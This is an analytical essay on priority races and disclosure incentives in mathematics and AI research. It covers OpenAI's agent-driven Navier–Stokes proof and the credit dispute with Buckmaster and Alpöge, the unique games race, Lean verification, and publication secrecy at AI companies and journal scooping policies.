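| 6 September | Buckmaster spoke to OpenAI twice | Finished checking the proof in Lean |
| 7 September | Published just before midnight | |
| 8 September | | Published |

OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) reports that the company ran many copies of the model at once as agents, which could run code, read a stored copy of the internet and send messages to others in their group. Some groups tried to prove that the Navier–Stokes equations always behave well, and others tried to prove that they can break down. The agents also tried easier problems, and nearly 100 agents settled one about the Euler equations in about 50 hours. OpenAI then moved agents from the other Millennium problems to Navier–Stokes. The group that found the proof had about 10,000 agents and finished about 88 hours after the first agents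 started.

Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026) reports that OpenAI executives put the cost in the "millions of dollars". Willison calculated that the 300 billion tokens (pieces of text) the agents wrote on all the problems would cost $15 million at GPT-6 Astra's public prices. The agents wrote about 130 billion of those tokens while solving Navier–Stokes, and those would cost $6.5 million.

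In his message of 3 September, Buckmaster wrote that he and Alpöge had decided not to rush out a Lean file with an unpolished paper, because readers should first see an argument they could follow. Four days later they posted three papers, earlier than they had intended. Buckmaster apologized for the writing and said that the Euler paper "can only be described as AI slop". He would have preferred to spend weeks on it.

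They gave up readability but did not lower their standard of proof. They said they believed they had a fourth result, on an easier version of Navier–Stokes, but held it back because Lean had not finished checking it.

This is strong evidence that having a rival led the pair to publish earlier, because Buckmaster described the original plan in writing before he knew that OpenAI had a proof. It is weaker evidence that they did so for credit, since OpenAI had offered to let them go first and they would not necessarily have lost priority by waiting another day. Buckmaster also wanted to publish his account of OpenAI's conduct before the company gave its own.

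OpenAI had a checked proof on 6 September and briefed reporters two days later. Stan (2026), in *OpenAI says it solved Navier-Stokes. Nobody has seen the proof*, pointed out that the pair's Lean files were already public when OpenAI described its result on a press call. OpenAI posted its own proof and Lean files the same day.

### The authorship talks

OpenAI believed from the rumor that the pair, too, had solved Navier–Stokes. After Lean had checked OpenAI's proof, the company's Sébastien Bubeck wrote to Alpöge to suggest that they coordinate their releases. The Next Web's *OpenAI's Bubeck denies trying to cut Anthropic mathematician from credit* quotes the message, which Bubeck has confirmed. In it, he said that an internal model had found the proof "with very little human input" and offered the pair all the academic accolades. Bubeck and a colleague then talked with Buckmaster, who told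 them that he and Alpöge had solved the Euler problem instead.

The two sides agree on much of what happened next. OpenAI offered to let the pair publish first, and also suggested that Buckmaster write up the Navier–Stokes proof without Alpöge as an author. Buckmaster declined both.

Buckmaster says that Bubeck twice said he wanted Alpöge removed from authorship. Bubeck says that he never asked to remove Alpöge from Alpöge's own work, and only remarked that things would be simpler if Alpöge did not work for Anthropic. The accounts conflict less than they seem to, because the paper OpenAI offered Buckmaster was about OpenAI's own proof. Even on Bubeck's account, OpenAI offered one of two collaborators a paper on a famous result and left out the other because of his employer.

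Buckmaster and Bubeck also disagree about a threat. Buckmaster says that when he talked of going public, Bubeck replied, "Why would you ruin your career?" Bubeck says Buckmaster had threatened to take unfounded accusations to the press. Bubeck has apologized for his choice of words and says he took them back at once.

A third dispute is about how much people contributed to OpenAI's proof. Buckmaster says the claim of little human input turned out to be wrong, because he learned during the call that a whole team had worked on the problem. OpenAI's own account supports him in part, since its staff chose the easier problems, moved agents between problems and used its coding tool, Codex, to pass useful ideas between groups. Bubeck says nobody on the team knew enough about fluid dynamics to help with the mathematics. People could therefore have done a lot to direct the search while writing very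 little of the proof.

It is also unclear whether OpenAI was competing with two individuals or with a company. Buckmaster calls the work a purely personal collaboration, with no official involvement by either employer. Bubeck says the pair admitted using internal Anthropic models on their Euler proof, so he could not treat Alpöge as an independent academic. The Next Web notes that no independent process has tested either side's account of the private conversations.

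### Whether OpenAI used the pair's work

Buckmaster and Alpöge had put their drafts into Codex throughout the project. Buckmaster says he asked OpenAI whether it had trained the new model on those sessions and got no answer. According to Scientific American, he also alleges that OpenAI turned to the version of the problem with an outside force only after hearing about the pair's work.

OpenAI replied that neither its researchers nor its agents saw the pair's work before its release, and that nobody looked up their data. It added that de-identified data from the pair's use of its products was unlikely to have helped improve its models, but that it could not rule this out. According to Axios, the company does not train on business customers' data by default, and users of personal accounts can opt out. The dates do not settle whether the pair's data was used, because they had their proof almost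 two weeks before the new model's training began.

The proofs are ambiguous evidence. Howlett reports in *OpenAI claims blockbuster math breakthrough amid swirl of controversy* that OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof uses a method similar to that of the pair's Euler proof, while Bubeck said that OpenAI's own Euler proof used completely different means. Buckmaster thought the similarity suspicious because almost nobody else was working on the forced problem. But Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa had published the method, and the agents could read a stored copy of the internet. The official prize problem also includes a smooth force in both versions that would show a breakdown, so any agents OpenAI assigned to those versions would have been working on the forced problem from the start.

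The Next Web lists the facts that would help settle the matter: which products and plans the pair used, whether OpenAI could have trained on that data, and what the agents' logs contain. The logs would also show when the agents turned to forcing. Outsiders cannot yet see these records, and the public evidence establishes that a rumor started OpenAI's effort, but not that the pair's drafts helped it succeed.

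### What OpenAI revealed about its model

OpenAI's announcement made public both the theorem and the existence of an unreleased model "significantly more capable than GPT-6 Astra". The model had begun training eleven days earlier and was still being trained.

The company disclosed much about how it had used the model, including the number of agents, how it divided them and how much text they wrote. It disclosed nothing about how it had trained the model and did not release the weights. Rivals learned what such a system could do and roughly what it cost to run. They could copy the arrangement of agents but not the model. Governments and the public learned that the model existed before anyone outside the company could use it. The European Mathematical Society's *EMS statement on Navier–Stokes announcement* (2026), one of several declarations by mathematicians around this time, called the lack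 of outside access a major problem for open science.

OpenAI said it made the disclosure because the world should know how fast AI is progressing and what to expect from future models. Its later behavior is consistent with that. On 21 September, OpenAI's *Advisory Group on Mathematics and Artificial Intelligence* reported that the same model had solved more than 100 long-standing problems, although there was no sign of a rival about to announce the same results.

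But a wish to inform the public does not explain why OpenAI chose these problems on 1 September. The Next Web reports that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, traced the effort to online talk of a success by Anthropic and said that OpenAI wanted to see whether its own model could match it. Willison thinks OpenAI saw a chance to demonstrate the power of its latest model. A company could intend the same announcement both to warn the public and to impress customers.

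OpenAI seems to have cared less about the usual scientific credit. It offered the pair the academic accolades, said it would not claim the prize money, and acknowledged their priority on the forced Euler problem, but it was unwilling to give up the chance to announce that its model had found the Navier–Stokes proof. For a company that sells models, the valuable kind of priority is having the first model to do something, regardless of who is named on the paper.

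### The rumor effect

OpenAI's effort began with a false rumor that two Millennium problems had been solved. Buckmaster and Alpöge had come close to solving one. The rumor still led OpenAI to a correct proof, because it convinced people with enough computing power that the search was worth paying for.

Suppose a company would gain $50 million worth of attention from announcing a proof, and the search costs $6.5 million. If it thinks there is a 5% chance that its model can find one, it should expect to lose $4 million. If a rumor raises its estimate to 40%, it should expect to gain $13.5 million. The rumor changes the decision without revealing any step of the proof. It also narrows the choice of target. There were six open Millennium problems, so a company that believed two of them had been solved would give each, on average, a one-in-three chance of being solvable with current methods.

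Rivals had already benefited from knowing that the transistor and OpenAI's o1 were possible, but they can now catch up faster. OpenAI went from hearing a rumor to having a proof in less than four days, so a team can lose a lead of months within a week.

In the timing model, the rival's monthly rate of publication, λ, was fixed, but a leak raises it sharply. Buckmaster believed that almost nobody else was trying his approach, and a pair with no close rival could sensibly spend several weeks writing. But if a rival with thousands of agents is likely to need about a week, λ is about 4.3, well above the threshold of one third at which a researcher in the model should publish at once.

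A rumor is an especially bad kind of disclosure for the researcher it concerns, because rivals learn where to look, as they would from a publication, but the researcher gets no credit. Buckmaster heard about the rumor from a colleague, who had heard it from an analyst in Britain, and by then he could not stop it. Researchers who expect such rumors may discuss unfinished work with fewer people, or publish sooner to secure their claim. They would then show both habits Merton described, secrecy first and haste afterwards.

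The effect matters for safety as well as credit. Willison quotes the computer scientist Anil Madhavapeddy as observing that a rumor of a software bug is now enough for someone to find a way to exploit it, since anyone can set agents to look for it. This weakens the case for publishing a warning early and the details later. If a team announces that a particular program has a serious flaw, attackers with capable agents may be able to work out the rest before the owners repair it, whereas they learn little about where to look if the team announces only that its model can find flaws in software.

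### Minzer, Fei and Wang

A rumor about OpenAI soon had the opposite effect and hurried a team that had already finished. Dor Minzer, an MIT professor, is an expert on the unique games conjecture, one of the most famous open problems in theoretical computer science. On 11 September, according to Quanta Magazine's *As AI Closed In on 'Unique Games' Proof* (2026), friends began to message him that OpenAI had proved the conjecture and might announce the proof any day. They suggested that if he had results of his own, he should share them immediately.

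The Unique Games Conjecture, which Subhash Khot proposed in 2002, is about problems with many rules, each linking two choices so that either choice determines the other. Khot conjectured that even when some solution satisfies nearly all the rules, finding one that satisfies even a small fraction is NP-hard, so an efficient method is unlikely to exist. If some solution satisfies every rule, the problem is easy, because one can guess the first choice and follow the rules from there. This shortcut fails in a 4-to-1 game, because a choice on one side can leave four options open on the other.

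In *On the Hardness of 4-to-1 Games with Perfect Completeness* (2026), Fei, Minzer and Wang proved that 4-to-1 games are hard in this sense even when a perfect solution exists. Their result also answers a well-known question about coloring networks so that connected points have different colors. If a network needs only three colors, finding a valid coloring is NP-hard even with a hundred colors, or any other fixed number. Earlier researchers had proved this for up to five.

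According to the Chinese-language Huxiu article *7年心血恐被AI抢先，数学家带两名中国博士生，3天赶出95页论文* (2026), the three had found the proof in April 2026. They were still writing it up five months later. Three days after the first message, they posted a 95-page version on a preprint site for complexity theory. They explained in a note on the first page that the mathematics was complete but the paper was not in the state they would have liked. Some sections were little more than definitions, theorems and proofs. They posted a polished version on 8 October.

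If the team would otherwise have waited for the polished version, the rumor brought disclosure forward by 24 days. This is a rough estimate, and the true figure could be larger, because the team might have spent longer polishing if it had no rival.

Hurrying was also a good decision under the usual rules of credit. On 6 October, OpenAI released proofs of the unique games conjecture, the hardness of 2-to-1 games with perfect solutions (a stronger result than the one for 4-to-1 games) and the coloring result. The three had published 22 days earlier. If they had waited for the polished version, they would have published two days after OpenAI. Unlike the structural biologists with their dated deposits, they would have had no public record that they had worked independently.

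This is the clearest case in these events of individuals hurrying for credit. Minzer is a professor and his coauthors are graduate students. They had no product to sell, and the proof had been ready for months. They may also have hurried to get readers, since few people would have noticed their paper on the day of a much larger announcement.

The October version says that the authors came up with the mathematical ideas themselves and used ChatGPT only for polishing and proofreading. A year or two earlier, few authors would have thought to claim credit for finding a proof without AI.

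### OpenAI's October release

OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* announced the results of 6 October. Aaronson (2026), in *The Mathocalypse*, counted 372 results, and Huxiu put the number of manuscripts at 722. On average, a result took about as much computing as three hours of thinking on ChatGPT Pro, the company's most expensive subscription. Dent (2026), in *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems*, reports that most of the results came from a single prompt to a single agent.

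OpenAI took longer to release this proof than the Navier–Stokes proof, which it had published within three days of finding it. The unique games paper is dated 23 September, so the proof was at least 13 days old when the paper appeared, and nearly four weeks old if the rumor of 11 September was right. In the meantime, OpenAI consulted an independent group of mathematicians about how to release the results.

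We would expect this difference if competition had hurried the first announcement. The company had reason to think that Buckmaster and Alpöge were about to publish in September, but no reason to expect a rival to publish most of the October results. However, critics had also attacked the company's behavior in September, and hundreds of papers take longer to prepare than one. The comparison therefore suggests that a rival speeds up a company's disclosure, but does not isolate the effect.

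Some of the papers still contained errors despite the extra time. Huxiu reported that, the day after the release, OpenAI withdrew a manuscript with a wrong sign and two others that depended on it, and repaired 14 more. Those 17 were about 2.4% of the 722 manuscripts, after one day of checking by mathematicians. *OpenAI Math Collection* (2026), a catalogue of the results, quotes OpenAI's earlier warning that "some of the unformalized results could have issues", meaning those that Lean had not checked.

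The unique games proof has a Lean version, but the complexity theorist Dana Moshkovitz, who had worked toward the conjecture for much of her career, found the paper almost unreadable. In messages published by her husband, Aaronson, she complained of irrelevant citations and unexplained steps, and said it was "impossible to read it without AI help".

Other researchers started to rely on the result anyway. In November, *Min-CSPs on Complete Instances III* (2026) assumed the conjecture in one of its theorems and noted that OpenAI's announced proof would make that assumption unnecessary. The paper names the company, but no individual, as the source of the proof. If that becomes the custom, the employees who run these models will gain little personal priority from a fast release, and the company's interests will matter more in deciding when to publish.

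OpenAI also published statistics on how many problems the model had attempted. These partly address an earlier complaint by Adamczewski and Bloom that companies announced their successes without saying how often they failed. A company racing to publish one proof has little reason to disclose such statistics.

### How computer checking changes the race

Checking proofs in Lean changes what a researcher gains by waiting to publish. Other mathematicians used to need months or years to validate a difficult proof. If the formal statement matches the claimed result, a researcher can now publish a proof that Lean has already checked, and waiting longer improves only the explanation.

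Suppose, in the timing model, that a checked proof starts at 80 points of credit instead of 50, because its author gets most of the credit for being right, and that the gap to 100 closes at the same speed as before. With a slow rival (λ = 0.02), the best wait falls from 6.5 months to 3.8. The rival's rate above which the researcher should publish at once falls from 0.33 a month to 0.083. Automatic checking therefore removes one danger of haste, the publication of false results, but also makes haste more attractive.

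### Individuals and companies

The researchers in these cases hurried only a little. Buckmaster and Alpöge had a checked proof for 16 days before they published, and Fei and colleagues had theirs for five months. Competition led them to skip some weeks of rewriting, but there is no sign that it led them to publish mathematics they did not believe.

Competition affected OpenAI before it had a proof to release. The company spent millions of dollars to produce one because of a rumor about a competitor. Without the rumor, there might have been no Navier–Stokes paper that September, and a study that compared only the dates of finished papers would miss this. Rivalry can thus determine which capabilities companies demonstrate, as well as when the public hears of them.

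Banerjee and colleagues' model of sharing helps explain why a small team might publish at once while a company holds on to its results. In a race to solve a problem with two equally hard steps, suppose a company has 90% of the ability and a lone researcher has 10%. If the researcher solves the first step, she should keep it secret only if the second would earn more than ten times as much credit, because the company will probably solve the second step first. The company should keep its first step secret if the second would earn more than about 1.11 times as much. As AI gives a few companies a larger share of the ability in a field, individuals have more reason to publish each advance quickly, and the companies have more reason to wait for something bigger.

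Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa published their steps over several years, as good scientific practice requires, and two teams with powerful models used them to solve the problem first. Buckmaster said that Martínez-Zoroa deserves a Fields Medal. Martínez-Zoroa told Quanta Magazine that it would have been nice to finish the problem themselves. Researchers with a promising method may keep quiet about it if colleagues and prize committees give most of the credit to whoever ran the last search instead of rewarding the earlier steps generously.

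### How far mathematics resembles machine learning

Mathematicians agree in advance on which open problems are important, much as machine learning researchers agree on benchmarks, and both groups use preprints to establish when they made a claim. The reward for proving a famous theorem is more concentrated and lasts longer than the reward for a benchmark record, so the last days of a mathematical race should be more intense than a typical race for a record.

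Mathematicians also have to disclose more to get credit for a theorem than a company does for a record score, because the claim is worth little without the proof. OpenAI could brief reporters only hours before it released its Navier–Stokes proof. It announced what the model had achieved but kept the training method secret, as machine learning companies usually do.

The largest difference is in the possible harm. A real fluid is made of molecules and cannot reach infinite speed, so the Navier–Stokes theorem has no immediate practical use, and an attacker gains nothing from it. Nobody in these races had to choose between being first and protecting other people, so the races don't show whether researchers who would post a rough proof within three days would delay a paper that helped attackers.

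The rumor effect probably carries over to machine learning with the least change. Researchers move between companies and talk to one another, and their employers can use large amounts of computing power to test a hint. A new training method is harder to check than a proof, since no program can certify that it works, and a full training run takes longer than 88 hours. A laboratory that hears a competitor has made an approach work would therefore need longer to catch up than OpenAI did in September, but it would know where to start just as quickly.

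## Employers that restrict publication

If researchers strongly want public credit, an employer that stops them from publishing should have to pay them more or lose some of them to employers that allow it. Economists have measured this effect among biologists. Several AI companies have become more secretive since 2023, which makes it possible to look for the same effect in machine learning, though the evidence there is much rougher.

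### What scientists give up in order to publish

A simple comparison of salaries at firms that allow publishing and firms that forbid it can misstate how much pay scientists give up for the freedom to publish, because the ablest scientists tend to get both more money and more freedom. Suppose two biologists each have an offer from a firm that forbids publishing and another from a firm that allows it and pays 17% less. The abler one can choose between $130,000 and $108,000, and the other between $100,000 and $83,000. If the abler one takes the job that allows publishing and the other takes the job that forbids it, a salary survey will show that the job allowing publishing pays $8,000 more.

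In *Do Scientists Pay to Be Scientists?*, Stern (2004) compared job offers made to the same person. He surveyed biologists who were finishing a first postdoctoral fellowship at a leading university or medical center, and collected data on 164 job offers made to 66 people who had more than one. He asked about the salary, whether researchers could publish, how strongly the employer rewarded publishing, and whether the biologist could continue their postdoctoral projects.

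When Stern compared job offers without accounting for who received them, science-oriented jobs seemed to pay slightly more, though the difference was not statistically significant. Among offers to the same person, they paid less. Williams (2015) puts the discount at about 20% in the lecture notes *Scientific workforce*, but the estimate, −0.19 on the logarithm of salary, corresponds to about 17%. The result was similar when Stern looked only at jobs outside universities.

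The discount may understate how much scientists value openness. In Stern's model, the salary is

w = γβ₀ + γ(φβₛ − αₛ)S,

where γ is the scientist's ability and S is 1 for an open employer and 0 for a closed one. An employer of either kind gains β₀ per unit of ability, and an open one gains an extra βₛ, perhaps because its scientists learn more from outsiders. The scientist can bargain for a share φ of that extra, and values openness at αₛ. If openness makes a scientist worth 10% more to the employer and the scientist gets half of the gain, a 17% discount means that the scientist values openness at 22% of salary.

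As Williams notes, the study can't rule out that scientists accept less pay now to build a public record that will get them a better job later. Such scientists still want credit, but money could make up for losing it more easily than if they wanted recognition for its own sake. The pay difference also reflects the value of being able to publish at all, along with other freedoms, so a biologist who would take a lower salary to publish might not mind publishing second.

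Individual scientists can also differ widely from the average in how much they value publishing. Sauermann and Roach (2014), in *Not all scientists pay to be scientists*, surveyed more than 1,900 science and engineering PhD candidates who were about to look for work. Some would not give up publishing for almost any salary, but over a third of those most likely to go into industrial research would give it up without extra pay. Candidates wanted more pay to give it up if they sought recognition from their peers, trained at top institutions or rated their own ability highly.

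Sauermann and Roach point out in *The Price of Silence*, a survey of 1,400 junior life scientists, that a firm can keep its results secret cheaply by hiring scientists who care little about publishing, but that those scientists may be less able. An AI company that banned publication could therefore fill every post and still lose the people it most wanted, and its staff numbers would not show the loss.

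Pay gaps between whole sectors are even harder to interpret, partly because different people choose each sector. *How much does it cost to be a scientist?* reports a 2016 comparison in which the gap between university and industry pay fell from 28% to 13% after adjusting for these differences.

### Openness as a way to recruit

Bostrom argued in *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* (2017) that AI researchers prefer employers who let them publish and speak at conferences, partly because this shows their peers and other employers how good they are. He thought this motive was probably strongest among the most capable young researchers, who have the most to gain from showing their ability. A company that wants to hire them therefore has a reason to be open even if it doesn't care about scientific progress.

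Apple, the best-known example, used to forbid its AI researchers to publish, which according to Fortune (2016) hurt its ability to attract top talent. Yann LeCun, who ran Facebook's AI research, said in Business Insider's *Apple is finally going to start publishing its AI research* that his laboratory required researchers to publish, and that if a company tells them they can't talk about their work, "you basically ruin their career". In December 2016, Apple's director of AI research, Russ Salakhutdinov, announced at the NeurIPS conference that the company would start to publish. He said the goal was to attract and keep talent, according to SiliconANGLE's *Apple to start publishing its artificial intelligence research* (2016).

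Apple is unusually secretive, so the fact that it gave up some secrecy is fairly good evidence that its ban on publishing was hurting it. LeCun is a less reliable source, because he was competing with Apple for the same people. Fortune mentions another harm: Apple's silence made some people doubt that it was at the cutting edge. Customers and investors can have that doubt as well as recruits. Apple promised only that its researchers could publish, which is little evidence of how soon they needed to.

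### The turn toward secrecy

When OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, its technical report gave the model's scores on many exams and benchmarks but left out the model's size, the hardware and amount of computing used to train it, the training method and how OpenAI built the dataset. OpenAI cited competition and safety as reasons.

Google DeepMind produced 12% of the world's most-cited AI papers in 2022, according to figures quoted by Sifted. In April 2025, seven current and former DeepMind scientists told the Financial Times that stricter vetting and more bureaucracy had made it harder to publish. The Next Web's *DeepMind’s new research restrictions threaten AI innovation, warns Iris.ai CEO* (2025) reports that the scientists said the aim was to protect the company's lead. ITdaily's *Gemini Above All* reports that managers sometimes held papers for up to six months and blocked others entirely.

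The blocked work reportedly included research that showed Google's models performing poorly, and Sherwood News' *Google’s DeepMind is withholding AI research for competitive advantage* adds that DeepMind also held back research on weaknesses in OpenAI's models. If so, the vetting affected both what outsiders learned about capabilities and when, because flattering results were more likely to be published. DeepMind replied that it still publishes hundreds of papers a year, according to a summary on joshuaberkowitz.us, a personal blog. This reply and the scientists' account could both be true if the restrictions mainly affect the papers that rivals would most like to read.

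How much credit a researcher can expect to lose from a six-month embargo depends on the competition. For a finished paper that would not improve with more time, the timing model gives a slow rival (λ = 0.02) an 11% chance of publishing first during the embargo and an active rival (λ = 0.2) a 70% chance. If a scooped researcher keeps 80% of the credit, the expected loss is about 2% of the credit with a slow rival and 14% with an active one. A researcher who would give up 17% of their salary to be allowed to publish should then accept the embargo, even with an active rival, for a raise of between 2 and 3% of salary. If being scooped meant losing all the credit, the raise would have to be about 12%. An embargo is therefore a weaker test than a ban of how much researchers want credit, unless they greatly overestimate the harm of being scooped, as structural biologists seem to.

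Counts of papers suggest that many AI companies publish little. The Stanford researcher John Ioannidis and his team studied all 317 private AI companies that had been worth more than $1 billion at some time between 1998 and 2025. They counted papers and preprints whose first or corresponding author worked at the company. More than half had none (许, 2026, *超半数AI初创企业从未发表研究论文*). OpenAI accounted for nearly 40% of the citations, but only eight of its roughly 4,500 employees had five or more such papers.

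The count of eight is less striking than it looks, because many employees don't do research and the count omits people in the middle of long author lists. The study also excluded Google, Meta and other public companies, and did not track blog posts or technical reports, where much of the industry's research now appears.

LeCun's company, AMI Labs, develops world models (systems that learn to predict how their surroundings will change) and is keeping much of its work secret, according to ClawBeat's *World model companies are keeping a lot of secrets* (2026), an automated summary of a TechCrunch article. *AI labs sought control over what outside evaluators publish, Reuters says* (Stan, 2026) reports that Anthropic and OpenAI have sought significant control over what outside evaluators may publish about their models because they worry about trade secrets. These evaluators have their own reputations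 to build, so the companies' restrictions can limit credit for outsiders as well as employees.

### Why secrecy became worth its price

The companies could have changed their behavior even if their researchers want credit as much as ever. Williams describes a model by the economists Aghion, Dewatripont and Stein in which a drug worth $10 billion needs ten successful stages of research. Scientists accept lower pay to choose their own work, while a firm that controls them can assign them the most profitable work. If each stage has an even chance of success, the project is worth about $10 million before the first stage, so saving $170,000 on a team's wages is worth considering. Before the last stage, the project is worth $5 billion, and the same saving is trivial compared with the value of a slightly better chance of finishing.

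The model is about who chooses the research, but the same reasoning applies to publication. In 2016, much AI research was many steps from a product, and openness was a cheap way to attract good researchers. A training method that improves a company's main product this year is close to the last step, so the company can afford to compensate its researchers for not publishing.

Patents make the change sharper in AI than in Stern's field. The AI researcher Nur Ahmed, quoted by 许, points out that drug companies can patent what they publish, while AI companies often gain little from disclosing an advance. The usual cautionary example is Google's 2017 paper on the transformer, the design behind today's language models. Google patented parts of it, but according to the AI ethicist Mohamed Abdalla, nobody paid Google for it. A biologist's employer may lose less by allowing publication than an AI company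 does, and Stern's discount may be a poor guide to what an AI company would have to pay.

### Whether researchers left

According to a summary on joshuaberkowitz.us, the Financial Times reported that DeepMind's new publication rules had contributed to departures. ITdaily quotes the view that being unable to publish is a "career killer". These accounts come from people willing to talk to a reporter about an employer, and such people are more likely than their colleagues to be unhappy with it.

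The AlphaFold researchers are a more informative group because they had won as much public credit as anyone in the field. DeepMind has since broken up their team. By July 2026, five years after the original paper came out, nearly a quarter of its full-time DeepMind authors had left the company, according to 凤凰网科技's *专注Gemini 谷歌解散AI系统AlphaFold团队* (2026). That is between 5 and 6% a year, which is hardly a mass departure. Most of the others had moved to different projects, and Randolph notes in *Why Google DeepMind broke up the AlphaFold team* that the system had largely done the job they built it for.

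John Jumper, who shared the Nobel Prize for AlphaFold, left DeepMind for Anthropic in June 2026 with two colleagues. Jumper and one of the two had been working on AI coding, where Google was trying to catch up. Fortune (2026) describes several other troubles at DeepMind, including delayed models and a dispute with staff over defense contracts. Their choice of employer is also evidence that restrictions on publishing were not the main reason they left. Anthropic has itself tried to control what evaluators publish, and a researcher who mainly wanted freedom to publish could have gone to a university.

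Researchers have been moving to companies that restrict publication. Frazier (2026), in *Why We Opted Not to Work at the AI Labs*, explains a decision to turn the companies down, but warns that they are drawing professors and students away from universities. This shows that publishing restrictions don't outweigh everything else the companies offer, though researchers may still care about them. At Stern's discount, an employer that restricts publication would have to pay about 21% more than one that doesn't, and a company that pays twice a professor's salary exceeds that premium several times over. The companies also offer computing power that few universities can match.

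### Credit without methods

Besides pay, a reputation among colleagues may substitute for public credit. Colleagues inside a company know who made a model work, and when researchers move often between a few large companies, they take that knowledge with them. Researchers who want a publication record mainly to impress future employers can then do without one. This would explain why many researchers have stayed at DeepMind and OpenAI despite the restrictions. It would also mean that employees of such companies feel less pressure to disclose quickly than university researchers do.

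But researchers can get public credit without publishing a method. In its report on GPT-4, OpenAI named the people who had worked on each part of the model but kept the model's design secret. In July 2026, Levent Alpöge of Anthropic announced on X that he had used Claude Fable 5 to find a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture, a long-standing open problem in mathematics. Hammersley (2026), in *Frontier models, transparency and trust*, points out that he did so in a tweet rather than a preprint. The tweet had more than 39 million views by 27 July. Alpöge got credit for a discovery, and the public learned what the model could do but nothing about how Anthropic had trained it.

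Pay and reputation inside the company explain why people accept the restrictions. The move to posts and scores helps explain why companies that publish few methods still announce so much, as when OpenAI disclosed an unreleased model in September 2026. The evidence for the second explanation is mostly anecdotal, and the same posts also advertise the company's products. If it is right, though, a ban on papers will mainly hide the method and do little to delay news that a capability exists.

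Companies are also selective about which facts they release. *AI leaders say they want to be transparent* (Ritchie, 2026) notes that Sam Altman and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promise openness, yet their companies do not say how much computing power they used to train each model. That figure would help outsiders follow the field's progress, but neither the wish for credit nor commercial interest gives anyone much reason to release it.

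### The commercial explanation

A company can have good reasons to announce a capability quickly even if none of its researchers wants credit. Customers choosing a supplier may not wait for a better model unless they know it is coming. Investors have to judge research they can't inspect, and a record score is one of the few things they can compare. Recruits want to join a leading team. Governments may also treat announcements as a sign of which country is ahead, so a company that wants contracts, subsidies or lighter rules has a reason to respond immediately to a foreign rival's announcement.

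A company can also have commercial motives for publishing its methods, and Bostrom lists several. Doing original research in the open helps the company keep up with what others discover. Copying takes time, so the company still has a head start after it publishes. It may also own something that becomes more valuable when an idea spreads, as when a software firm gives away a program and sells technical support. Even full disclosure of a method is therefore weak evidence that a researcher wanted recognition.

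The motives do lead to somewhat different predictions about timing and content.

| Motive | When the announcement should come | What it should emphasize |
|---|---|---|
| Researchers' credit | When a rival is close to the same result | Names of individuals, and the date of the discovery |
| Recruitment | When the company is hiring, or after well-known people leave | The team and its resources |
| Investors | Before the company raises money | Records and the pace of progress |
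| Customers | When the product is ready, or just before a rival's launch | Prices, and performance on customers' tasks |
| National competition | After a foreign release, or before a government decision | Comparisons with foreign models |

Recruitment is the reason for openness that is hardest to separate from credit, because it partly depends on researchers wanting credit. Apple began letting its researchers publish so that it could hire people who wanted to. If researchers stopped caring about recognition, that reason for openness would disappear. Their desire for credit can therefore influence a company's publication policy through hiring, even when managers time every announcement for commercial reasons.

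Stern's method could be applied to machine learning. Researchers with several job offers would report the salary and shares in each, whether they could publish, how long an embargo could last, and whether the company would name them in its announcements. If they accepted less money for a shorter embargo, the difference would show how much they value publishing sooner, which Stern's study could not show. If being named in a blog post made up for most of what they lose by not publishing papers, that would be good evidence that public credit has moved to announcements.

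Another test could use DeepMind's own records to compare departures from its generative AI teams, where the restrictions seem to have fallen most heavily, with departures from its biology or physics teams, before and after the change. Rivals also compete harder for generative AI researchers, so a rise in departures alone would not show that the restrictions caused it. It would also matter whether those who left took jobs with more freedom to publish, and whether they took a pay cut to get it.

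The best evidence about the timing of announcements would be internal messages showing who asked for a particular date. Without them, outsiders could compare announcements that name individual researchers with those that name only the company. If both came equally soon after a rival's result, the company's interests would be enough to explain the speed. If researchers regularly posted results on their own accounts before the company was ready to announce them, commercial motives would explain much less.

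## Rules and norms that could change the incentive

How much researchers fear being scooped depends on how editors, reviewers and colleagues treat the second paper to report a result, and they can choose to treat it better. They can also recognize the date on which a researcher registers a result without revealing it, or give credit to researchers who wait to publish. Biologists and security researchers already do some of these things, as astronomers did four centuries ago, but machine learning researchers have seriously tried few of them.

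### Protecting the paper that came second

In January 2018, the editors of *PLOS Biology*, a selective journal, announced in *The importance of being second* that they would consider papers that confirmed or extended a recent study. Many journals reject such papers for lack of novelty. The authors had to submit within six months of the first paper's appearance in a journal or as a preprint. The editors argued, as Merton had, that a second independent finding increases confidence in the first. They considered this accidental replication even better than a costly replication study done afterwards.

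Kim and Corn (2018), in *Sometimes you're the scooper, and sometimes you get scooped*, describe an early case from both sides. Jacob Corn's laboratory in Berkeley had found that some guide molecules used in gene editing provoke an immune reaction in cells. The group finished writing its paper on 21 February 2018. Two days later, Jin-Soo Kim's laboratory in South Korea published much the same conclusion. Corn assumed that his group's paper would go unpublished, but the editor at *PLOS Biology* told him about the policy, and he submitted the paper on 26 February without new experiments. The journal accepted it. Kim was pleased because a second paper would confirm the first and bring it more readers.

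Corn learned of the policy only after the scoop, so it can't have affected how fast his group worked. The case shows that a journal can make coming second less damaging, but not that researchers who know this will take more time.

PLOS later extended the policy to its other selective journals, which had previously protected authors only from the day they submitted. PLOS's *The importance of being second*, a post with the same title as the original editorial, reports that the scooped papers *PLOS Biology* considered were thorough and of high quality, though it gives no figures. Hill and Stein found that scooped teams lost citations mainly by ending up in lesser journals. If that relationship is causal, a policy that gets scooped papers into the same journals as the winners could remove most of the citation penalty.

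EMBO, a European organization of life scientists, offers protection on different terms. According to The Publication Plan's *Preprints support from EMBO and big biology* (2016), its journals would disregard any rival paper that appeared after an author posted a preprint, if the author submitted to the journal within four months. EMBO's *New policies on preprints and extended scooping protection* (2021) describes a similar four-month rule at 17 journals for papers that come through a shared reviewing service. EMBO now promises to consider a paper regardless of what others publish after it is posted as a preprint or submitted.

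The two schemes have nearly opposite effects on when an author should disclose. Suppose a rival publishes on 1 March. Under the PLOS policy, an author who has told nobody about her work can keep improving it and submit by 1 September. Under EMBO's, she is sure of protection only if she had already posted or submitted her own paper before 1 March. She therefore has less reason to hurry if she relies on PLOS, but should post a preprint as soon as she can if she relies on EMBO. *Complementary Research* also lets PLOS editors look back further than six months for authors with a preprint. A field that wanted to slow the disclosure of dangerous results would have to copy PLOS's six-month window without the longer allowance for preprints.

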